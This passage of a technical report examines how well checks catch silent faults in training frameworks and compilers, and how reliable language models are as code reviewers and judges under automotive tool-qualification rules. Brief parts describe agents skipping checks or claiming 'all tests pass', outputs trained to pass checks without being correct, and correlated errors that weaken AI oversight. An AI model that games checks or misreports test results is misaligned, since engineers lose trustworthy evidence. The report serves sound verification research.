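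Validas's general recommendation of TCL3 for data and verification tools needs the same scrutiny as its recommendation of TCL1 for training tools. If a second program redraws every exported label and people compare the results with the images, TD1 may be justified for boxes that the labelling tool loses. TCL3 is right if nobody looks at the labels after export.

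## How often checks catch real faults in training and compiler software

An engineer who claims TCL1 for a training framework expects later checks to expose its errors. Whether they would depends on the kinds of faults real frameworks have, and researchers have collected many examples in the past few years. The most worrying faults cause *silent errors*, which are wrong results without a crash, exception or warning. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks, in which 24.3% of the bugs gave incorrect results without a crash.

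### Silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler

PyTorch includes a compiler, torch.compile, that turns a model written in Python into faster code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority over one year. In 57 of them, a compiled model silently gave wrong outputs, a problem almost as common as compiler crashes. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from converging during training.

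Li and colleagues then studied 116 confirmed silent bugs. In one example, a model holds the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and returns the next one each time it runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, so anyone who ran it only four times would have seen correct results. To save time, the compiler reuses code it has already generated if nothing relevant has changed, but here it failed to keep track of the model's counter.

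To measure how well existing tools find such bugs, Li and colleagues selected the 77 that had an identifiable fix and that they could reproduce on ordinary hardware. They ran five automatic testing techniques, most of which create small models, run each one with and without compilation, and report any difference. They credited a technique with finding a bug if one of its tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.

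| Where the bug was | Bugs in the benchmark | Found by at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the model's sequence of operations (its graph) | 15 | 0 |
| Translating the operations | 33 | 17 |
| Managing memory | 22 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 26 |

Together the five techniques found 33.8% of the bugs. The best two found 12 each.

None of the techniques found any of the 15 graph-related bugs. Four of these bugs need a different kind of test, such as running the compiled model several times. The other 11 involve ordinary Python logic or changes to the model's surroundings, which the techniques rarely include in their test models. The missed translation bugs are more surprising, because in 13 of 16 cases at least one technique had tested the faulty operation, but without the extreme values or unusual settings that trigger the bug. A list of the operations a test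 suite covers is therefore weak evidence of how likely the suite is to catch a bug.

The 33.8% applies only to bugs that were noticed and fixed. The benchmark excludes bugs that PyTorch's own tests caught before release, so its bugs may be harder to catch than a random sample of the compiler's faults. But it also excludes bugs that nobody has noticed yet, which may be harder still. Li and colleagues caution that their figures don't reflect the techniques' overall performance, since they ignored crashes and any bugs outside the benchmark.

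### What a falling loss can hide

During training, people mostly watch the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the training data. The framework changes the weights in many small steps to reduce it. If the loss jumps or stops falling, something is probably wrong. But the loss can also fall when the setup is faulty, because the model may still be learning.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights trained on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). The weights on different GPUs drifted apart while the loss curve still looked normal. The team took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it.

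Wen and colleagues found a more extreme case at Amazon. When a framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices in all 32 of the model's *experts*, the parallel sub-networks that share its work. The matrices were square, so checking their dimensions couldn't reveal the mistake. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell as usual, and the run passed the checks for stable training, which didn't test the value of the loss. Somebody who knew the correct starting loss would have spotted the mistake immediately.

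Rounding can cause silent errors too. In another of their cases, the framework stored weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. With the settings in use, a typical update was about 0.000005, so the new weight usually rounded back to the old one. A training step left unchanged 92% of the sampled weights it should have changed, and the loss looked normal.

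Even when the loss does reveal a fault, it can take a long time. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reproduced a bug in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's framework for training on many GPUs. When the framework split a model across several GPUs, it looked up the wrong numbers for some words. The first few layers showed large errors, but most of the error disappeared in the later layers. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. Without a correct run for comparison, the developers would have had no reason to suspect the loss curve.

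### Comparing one training step with a reference

TTrace found the same bug in a single step, which took 54 seconds. It runs the step on many GPUs and again on one, where the program is simpler and less likely to be wrong, and compares the intermediate values from the two runs. To locate a fault, it can give each layer the same input in both runs, so that an error in one layer doesn't spread to the next.

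The main difficulty is rounding. Splitting a calculation across GPUs changes the order in which they add numbers, so two correct runs give slightly different results. TTrace estimates the normal difference by running the single-GPU version twice, the second time with the input changed by about one rounding error. It reports a bug if a value differs between the single-GPU and many-GPU runs by much more than this. In the two bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted, the errors were around 100 times the number format's rounding error, while correct runs differed by about as much as the rounding error. They also considered proving the two programs equivalent, but found this impractical for large programs with custom GPU code.

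Wen and colleagues use a similar comparison in Plumbline, a system that Amazon runs on newly released models before its teams train them. It compares *gradients*, the numbers that tell the framework how to change each weight. For each group of weights, it calculates

s = (size of the difference between the two gradients) / (size of the reference gradient)

It also measures noise in two ways, as s between two identical runs of the framework and as s between a 16-bit and a 32-bit run of the reference. The group fails if s is more than four times the larger noise figure. If the noise figures are 0.3% and 0.5%, for example, the limit is 2%. In one real bug, the framework gave certain weights eight times the correct gradient. For those weights alone, s would be 700%.

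Many errors are much smaller than that, and the limit leaves little room to detect them. A run fails only if s is above 4 times the larger noise figure. Wen and colleagues examined the results for three models on three frameworks. In runs with no known defect, s reached up to 3.44 times that figure, so a slightly noisier model could fail without a defect. In failed runs with a known defect, s was at least 4.35 times the noise figure, but that minimum leaves out any defect that passed, such as one that produced only 3 times the noise.

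Most of Plumbline's other checks avoid the problem by requiring an exact match. Before the framework loads a model, one check fills every weight with a "not a number" marker, so any weight the framework fails to load stands out. Another trains the model for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and checks that the exported weights equal the originals. A third compares the training text with text prepared according to the model's official instructions. For one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the framework left out the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned when to stop.

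When a check needs a tolerance that could hide a fault, Plumbline plants that fault in a copy of the check's input. The check passes only if it also catches the planted fault. Because this happens on every run, it shows that the check can still catch that kind of fault in the case at hand, which a one-off fault injection study can't show. If Plumbline can't complete a comparison, it reports the result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

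Wen and colleagues used Plumbline on 13 combinations of three frameworks and five models and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. A coding agent chose which checks to run, but it couldn't change the rules for passing, and a person confirmed each problem. Checks that compare one part of the training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Checks on whole runs were the first to find 21 problems, only one of them silent.

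The figure of 29 partly reflects the order of the work. If a comparison of the training text reveals a problem before training begins, a check on the whole run cannot find it first. A better measure is the number of silent problems in runs that passed the whole-run checks, which was at least 16 of the 32.

### When the reference has the same fault

To avoid common-cause failures, Wen and colleagues never take a reference from the code they are testing. For the gradient comparison, they run the model's own published code on a CPU with 32-bit numbers, so the reference shares no GPU code with the framework and doesn't split the model up. They point out that comparing two runs of the same framework gives less protection when the model is new, because both runs use the framework's new code for that model.

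Sometimes a framework also uses the published code, so a bug in that code affects both sides of the gradient comparison, which then passes. Other models have no suitable reference. When Wen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they did not judge its layers because the library they normally rely on had no version of the model. The comparison also covers only one step and a model's first layers, so it misses faults that appear only in the full model or after many steps.

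Another common way to look for bugs is to compare results from different hardware, but this can miss a bug because both versions may follow the same faulty logic. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to study old bug reports and write tests for similar functions. They found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. Comparing CPU and GPU results could not have detected 96% of them, and 74% had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

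In about half the cases in *Ekka* (2026), a study of silent errors in software that runs language models, developers compared frameworks by hand once they knew something was wrong. Matching the intermediate values of two differently written programs takes a lot of work, which is one reason to automate it.

### Learning rules from healthy runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed TrainCheck, which infers rules from training programs that are known to work well and checks new runs against them during training. It doesn't need a reference for each model. One such rule might be that copies of the same weight on different GPUs stay equal. Checking that rule would have exposed BLOOM's problem early.

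TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 real silent errors that its developers reproduced. The University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025) reports that TrainCheck needed only one training step to detect them, that existing methods caught two of the 20, and that TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries.

TrainCheck learns its rules from example programs. If a framework fault affects every run in the same way, it will affect the examples too, and TrainCheck may learn the faulty behaviour as a rule. It is better suited to faults that make one run behave differently from the others.

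### Testing the model without its training software

Testing the model before training begins takes much less time. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library that runs 18 checks on a single batch of data, usually in about a second. One check replaces an image in the batch and tests whether the model's answers for the other images stay the same. It exposed a real bug in GCViT, a published image classifier whose predictions for an image depended on which other images were in the batch.

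Gwardys measured detection by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in models. He tuned the library on 103 models, then froze it and tested it on 191 models from families he hadn't used for tuning. This gave 2,561 faulty models. He counted a detection only if a tool failed the faulty model and passed its healthy version.

| Method | Planted bugs detected |
|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% |
| Watching for warning signs during 100 training steps | 48% |
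| Checking that the model can learn a single batch | 22% |
| Checking that one training step runs | 0% |

Without the comparison with healthy models, the second method would have scored 61%, because it also raised alarms on 24 of the 191 healthy models. torchtest2 failed 11 healthy models, some for real oddities, such as ignoring the input that marks padding. An early version that had passed all its own tests failed 21 of the 103 healthy models in the first set, so Gwardys recommends trying such tools on models that people actually use.

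The results on real bugs were very different. Gwardys identified nine silent bugs in a collection of PyTorch bugs that users had posted on Stack Overflow. A test of the model alone could catch three of them, and torchtest2 flagged all three. He judged that such a test could not catch 15 of the 18 silent errors that TrainCheck's developers had published, because they were in the compiler, the communication between GPUs, the user's training loop and other code around the model. He recreated two of the remaining three, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both.

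torchtest2 therefore detected 78% of the planted bugs but only five of the 27 real silent ones, or about 19%. The planted bugs were all in or close to the model, where the library can see them, but most of the real ones were not. Someone who used the 78% as the detection probability for framework faults would be badly wrong. A test of the finished model might catch some of the 15 errors that were out of reach, but only if they affected its answers enough to lower the score.

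### What evaluations missed at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software that ran its Claude models. The bugs made the models' answers worse in August and early September 2025, and tests of the finished models failed to reveal them.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it worse, and it peaked at 16% two days later. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

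The third was a fault in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing its next token from the most probable ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that nobody had known about, because the workaround had been hiding it. After compilation, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

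The fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing hardware did help in this case.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and early releases to a small group of users. It says the evaluations didn't show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users' complaints prompted the investigation in late August, some weeks after the first reports.

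An average score also reveals little about a fault that affects few requests. If misrouting lowered a model's accuracy from 95% to 85% for 0.8% of requests, the average would fall by only 0.08 percentage points, and a test would need about 460,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Those questions would have to go through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, and has developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

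Evaluations do catch many silent errors. *Ekka* reports that 43.8% of the issues it covers appeared as a loss of accuracy, although the final output gave developers little help in finding the cause. The timing and the kinds of error differ between the three main ways of checking:

| Check | When it can give a result | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling loss | During training | Runs that stop, stall or become unstable | Wrong training text, lost updates, damage when exporting the model |
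| Final evaluation | After training | Errors that clearly lower the score | Rare errors, and faults in software that the evaluation doesn't use |
| Step-by-step comparison | Before a long run | Errors larger than the normal noise, and roughly where they start | Faults shared with the reference, and faults that need many steps |

A team that uses only the last of these would still miss faults such as Anthropic's routing error, because that error sent requests to the wrong servers after training.

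### Counts of bugs and detection rates

Many of these studies report how many bugs a method found, which shows that the bugs existed and that the method is useful, but not how many bugs it missed. Plumbline found 61 problems in the combinations that Wen and colleagues tested, which would be 87% of the total if there were 70 and 10% if there were 610. The same limit applies to the 31 silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found, and to another 23 that Li and colleagues found with their own testing tool.

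The number of bugs a check finds also depends on the quality of the software. A weak check may find many bugs in a poorly written framework, even if an excellent check finds none in a good one. The number also depends on the counting method. Wen and colleagues count each cause once per framework, so a fault that comes from a model's design can count more than once.

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need a list of faults that they made without using the method they are testing. Four of the studies have one:

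| Method | Faults on the list | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Five compiler testing techniques together | 77 fixed bugs in torch.compile | 26 |
| TTrace | 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM and a related library | 11 |
| TrainCheck | 20 reproduced training errors | 18 |
| torchtest2 | 2,561 planted bugs | 78% |
| torchtest2 | 27 real silent bugs from two collections | 5 |

TTrace detected all 11 bugs it was tested on, but even if those bugs were a random sample, the result would only show with 95% confidence that TTrace detects at least 76% of such bugs. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20, which is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%. In both cases, the people who built the system also chose and reproduced the bugs, and they may have found it easier to reproduce the kinds their system detects.

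Li and colleagues' figure is the most useful for someone grading a compiler, because they collected the bugs systematically, used an objective rule for what counted as a detection, and hadn't developed any of the five techniques themselves. With 77 bugs, the margin of error is still about ten percentage points either way. None of the 15 graph-related bugs was detected, but the true detection rate for such bugs could be as high as about 18%.

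Faults that one method finds can be used to test another. For example, hardware comparisons would have missed nearly all of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues found, and checks on whole runs missed at least half of Plumbline's 32 silent problems. A team can collect such evidence on its own tools with little effort. Whenever one check finds a fault, the team can run its other checks on the same faulty version and record which ones miss it.

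## Language models that check their own work or each other's

A language model can introduce a defect when it writes a function, and it can fail to catch one when it writes tests or reviews code. Its possible errors are harder to list than a compiler's, because people can ask it for almost anything in ordinary language and it may answer the same request differently the next time. Teams therefore depend heavily on later checks. They can have the same model or a different one review the output, or they can run tests or a proof checker.

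### When judging is easier than producing

Checking an answer often takes less work than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to confirm the result takes an instant. Similarly, a code reviewer can reject faulty code after finding one input that gives a wrong result. Accepting code is harder because the reviewer needs some reason to believe that no such input exists, so a model that is good at finding bugs can still be poor at judging whether any remain.

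The advantage disappears if the reviewer has to solve the problem again. If a model lists the hazards of a braking system and leaves one out, a reviewer can notice the gap only by thinking of the missing hazard. Judging answers to factual questions is similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but the smaller model got only 41% right when the same questions were multiple choice. If its written answers were right equally often, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong ones. On the same assumption, it accepted at least 16 of every 49 wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another developer.

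### Models as code reviewers

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide from the written requirement whether each program was correct, without running any tests. They frequently rejected correct programs, and they also accepted buggy ones, especially those with certain types of bug. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) also found that models frequently rejected correct programs.

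Jin and Chen found that models misjudged more programs when asked for more detail. They started with a plain yes-or-no question, then asked for an explanation as well, and finally for corrected code too. They suggest that the longer prompts encourage the models to find faults that aren't there.

Readers comparing these studies need to check how each one defines "false negative". Jin and Chen count a program that the model approves as a positive, so a false negative is a correct program that the model rejects, which this report calls a false alarm. Safety engineers often count a reported defect as a positive, so their false negative is a missed defect.

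Jin and Chen also propose a way to check a model's rejections. When the model rejects a program and supplies a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. If the original passes and the "fixed" version fails, the rejection was probably wrong. This can reduce false alarms but not misses, because a model that approves a buggy program supplies no fix to run.

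*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared judgements with test results on a larger scale, though with older models. Eight models made about 80,000 judgements of Java and Python functions, some written by people and some by the models themselves. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. Some false alarms came from models judging the wrong thing, such as rejecting a correct function because it was slow. The smaller models gave no usable verdict in about 15% of cases. An automatic pipeline has to treat these cases as failures, because if it only looks for the word "no", it will count a missing verdict as a pass.

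### A model reviewing its own work

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside help. A review can fail to help even if it finds most of the errors. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and ten are wrong. The model reviews them, flags seven of the wrong programs and 27 of the 90 correct ones, and rewrites all 34. If the rewriting repairs five of the seven but breaks five of the 27, there are still ten wrong programs.

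That result is now mainly of historical interest for coding, because models reviewing code often do more than reread their answers. They can run the program and see what happens. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a coding benchmark, agents ran tests, inspected the surrounding code and investigated why earlier attempts had failed. A crash is evidence from outside the model, but if the program returns 7, somebody still has to know whether 7 is right, and in many projects the same model decides that.

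*Coding Triangle* (2025) tested whether models could tell if test cases had the right expected outputs. QwQ-32B did best on official test cases, judging about 90% of them correctly. Those cases were all correct, so the result implies a false-alarm rate of about 10% but doesn't measure how often the model would miss a wrong case. When models judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong cases as correct.

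### One misread requirement

Suppose a requirement says that a heater must switch off once three of the last ten temperature readings exceed 80 °C. A model misreads this as three readings in a row and writes a function that starts counting again after every lower reading. It then writes tests from the same misreading:

| Readings (°C) | What the requirement demands | What the model's test expects | What the model's function does |
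|---|---|---|---|
| 81, 82, 83 | Switch off | Switch off | Switches off |
| 81, 79, 82, 78, 83 | Switch off | Stay on | Stays on |
| 70, 75, 79 | Stay on | Stay on | Stays on |

The function passes all three tests, even though the second row shows it leaving an overheating heater on. A correct function would fail that test.

Common measures of test quality don't reveal the problem. The tests run every line of the function, so coverage is 100%. They would also do well in mutation testing. The first test would fail if a tool changed "three" to "four", and the second would fail if it removed the instruction that restarts the count. The tests are very good at detecting departures from the model's interpretation of the requirement.

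Asking the model to write the tests in a fresh session may help, depending on why it misread the requirement. Suppose it misreads 10% of requirements on average. If it is equally likely to misread any of them, a fresh session will repeat a particular mistake at most 10% of the time, and the new tests will usually expose it. If it always misreads the same 10% in the same way, tests from a fresh session will never expose the mistake. Comparing versions of the function written in separate sessions would reveal misreadings that vary, but not constant ones.

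A person could easily catch the error by working out what should happen for "81, 79, 82, 78, 83" before seeing the model's answer. The people who write the requirement could also include this example in it. Either way, the expected result would come from someone who knows what the heater is for.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not repeat the first model's misreading, but the two are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used two public collections of results:

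| Collection | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm, after allowing for other differences. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. But choosing a second model from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will differ. In Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

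More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. A strong pair may still let fewer wrong answers through, because better models make fewer errors, but the second model catches a smaller share of the first one's errors than people might expect.

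How many wrong answers a check misses depends on how often both models are wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. For example, a writer and a judge might each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, with the judge answering every question itself and accepting only answers that match its own.

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Wrong answers the judge catches | Correct answers the judge flags |
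|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 33% | 93% | 20% |
| 4% | 60% | 88% | 20% |
| 12% | 60% | 64% | 10% |
| 12% | 97% | 42% | 10% |

The first row shows what a team would get if the models failed independently and chose their wrong answers at random. The 97% in the last row comes from two closely related Llama models on Helm. The judges in the last two rows catch far fewer errors but raise half as many false alarms. A team that sees only the flags might prefer one of these judges because it seems to flag good work less often.

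Goel and colleagues used a different measure of similarity, which corrects for the fact that accurate models often agree because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and they would choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 81.3% of the questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (91 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or about 0.52. A similarity of zero would mean that they agree no more than independent models would. The full version of the measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

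Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and still found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this pattern. In the experiment with nine judges, each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. Preventing a judge from grading its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias.

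Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the benchmarks. If the official answer is wrong, two good models may both answer correctly and be marked wrong. Goel and colleagues also point out that their results cover multiple-choice questions and don't show that similarity causes the higher marks. Two reviewers of a long program have many more ways to differ than two models choosing among four options. Even so, a team that wants credit for using a second model should measure how often that model misses the first model's real errors, even if the two come from different companies.

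### Votes and disagreements

Some teams ask several models and take the majority answer. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

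Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote discards this information, but a check could use it. If a lawyer reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, the check could miss only the questions that all 15 got wrong in the same way, which are at most 1.6% of the total. The models might disagree on so many questions that the lawyer would have little time for anything else. A team could reduce the work by using fewer models, but then all of them would make the same error more often.

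Language models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The large gap between the models and humans is therefore more informative than the models' correlations alone.

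### Letting a test or a proof decide

An external test can check code without relying on a model's opinion of it. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a check at Volvo Cars. Six models wrote four driving functions, 20 times each. The researchers' system checked whether each program compiled, ran and passed simulated traffic scenarios, then attached a report for the engineer reviewing the code. The prompts didn't describe the scenarios, so the models couldn't tailor their programs to them.

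On the simplest task, braking above a certain speed, GPT-4 succeeded 20 times out of 20, and the other models between 4 and 17 times. Two programs from the small model Mistral-7B put the car into reverse instead of braking. On a task that required a lane change, GPT-4 succeeded 18 times, while two of the other models succeeded only twice. The models are now old, but the order of the checks still makes sense, because nobody has to review a program that can't run. Nouri and colleagues intended the simulation only as a first filter. They designed just seven scenarios, and a program can pass them all and still fail in a situation they don't cover.

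A proof can cover every input, but somebody has to write down what to prove. In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (2024), models wrote C code for modules of real vehicle software, and the verifier Frama-C checked it against formal specifications that the models had been given. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), models turned written requirements for existing code into statements that a verifier then checked. A model that misread the heater requirement could do much more damage in the second arrangement. It would give the verifier the statement that the heater stays on until three readings in a row are too high, and the verifier could correctly prove this of faulty code.

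The developer also has to know that the check ran. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding agent for automotive software that checks its own code against the industry's rules. Developers can run the same checks themselves at any time, because a check that the agent can skip isn't reliable. They need a log from the test system as evidence, because an agent's statement that "all tests pass" is only another output of the tool.

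Training a model to pass a check, or selecting outputs that pass it, can produce outputs that pass without being correct. Retrying against the same tests increases this risk.

### Tests that reject good code and tests that pass bad code

Two audits that OpenAI published in 2026 show how often carefully chosen tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, and its solution has to pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

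- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests called a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original developers had fixed three problems at once, but the description covered only one of them.
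- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

Nearly all of these flaws cause false alarms. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

An audit that starts with failures is also unlikely to find tests that are too weak. If a test passes a wrong program, the model appears to have solved the problem, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. SWE-bench Verified may contain many such tests, but this audit couldn't show how many.

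OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, audited that too, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks as possibly broken. Agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and confirmed 200 of them. Engineers identified 249 in a separate review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests.

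This second audit did count tests that were too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30 tasks). The agents therefore seem to have been worst at noticing the kind of flaw that matters most for safety. Both figures may be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't selected.

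Models can pass broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best score had reached 80.3%. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, passed a weak test with an incomplete solution, or reproduced the original fix from its training data. On the older benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning.

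The share of tasks with weak tests isn't a miss rate either. To measure a miss rate, researchers need known wrong programs or a more thorough set of tests, like the one Stroebl and colleagues used. Rejecting correct programs also doesn't make up for accepting wrong ones. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks correctly, and the tests reject 20% of correct programs and accept 10% of wrong ones. The model scores 59%, which understates its ability, but about one in 20 of the accepted programs is still wrong.

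Teams that use generated tests as a safety check should therefore try both correct and faulty programs on them. A correct program written in an unusual way can show that the tests are too strict. For the heater, a useful faulty program would wait for three high readings in a row. If it passes, the team has found a misread requirement that it couldn't have found from coverage figures.

### Classifying an assistant as a tool

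Nicola Di Miscio and Francesco Saracino, safety engineers at Nvidia, have classified a language-model assistant under ISO 26262. The assistant reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for vehicles. It can report problems but can't change a requirement. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) explain in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* that checking thousands of project documents against each other means tens of millions of comparisons, which would take engineers tens of thousands of days.

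They divide the assistant's work into eight phases, only one of which depends mainly on a language model. Their list of errors that could reach the output includes damaged input, damaged results, false alarms and misses. They grade the assistant TI2 because it could hide a defect. They also grade it TD1, which depends on safeguards in its design, checks on its input and output, rules for how people use it, and later steps in the project. They expect these two grades to result in TCL1. They say that nobody may use the assistant as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

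Whether TD1 is justified depends mostly on how much checking people still do themselves. If engineers review every requirement as carefully as they did before, a miss by the assistant leaves the project no worse off. But teams use the assistant because engineers can't make all the comparisons. If it misses a contradiction between two documents that nobody else compares, only a later test or review can reveal the contradiction, and the team has to show that one probably would.

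Di Miscio and Saracino recognise that people may become complacent. Suppose engineers catch 80% of faulty requirements on their own and the assistant catches 60%. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 92%. But if the engineers relaxed and caught only 50%, the combined figure would be 80%, no better than the engineers achieved without the assistant. A team could measure this effect by planting faulty requirements and comparing how many the engineers catch with and without the assistant.

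Di Miscio and Saracino set the assistant to miss as little as possible, even if this means more false alarms, because an unnecessary second look takes little effort. They also want reliable review assistants in place before models start writing requirements. The assistants would then check the generated text, and people would supervise both the writing and the checking. That order is sensible, but if the same model or a similar one writes and reviews the text, the reviewer may repeat the writer's misreadings. It may then catch a smaller share of the model's mistakes than the team measured on human mistakes.

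Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* points out that rating a code-writing assistant TCL1 also requires the team to verify everything the assistant produces. The consultancy LHP advises companies to work out the level for each use of AI rather than assume TCL1.

The alternative would be to qualify the model itself, but Qt's *Axivion for AI powered workflows* claims that current generative models can't meet the requirements. In its Axivion product, Qt uses these models only to explain and prioritise the results of the code analysis, not to do the analysis. The claim helps Qt sell its product. Still, keeping the models out of the analysis has a practical advantage, because a wrong explanation can waste a developer's time but can't remove a warning.

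Aviation has similar arrangements because developers must qualify a tool unless they verify its output, a rule that *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) also describes. Without full verification, a model that writes source code for the most critical software would need TQL-1, which includes evidence of how its vendor developed it. Few airborne projects could obtain that evidence for a commercial language model. A model needs no qualification if it only rechecks work after a complete human review and the developers claim no credit for its check. They would have to qualify it if they skipped part of the human review because the model had found nothing.
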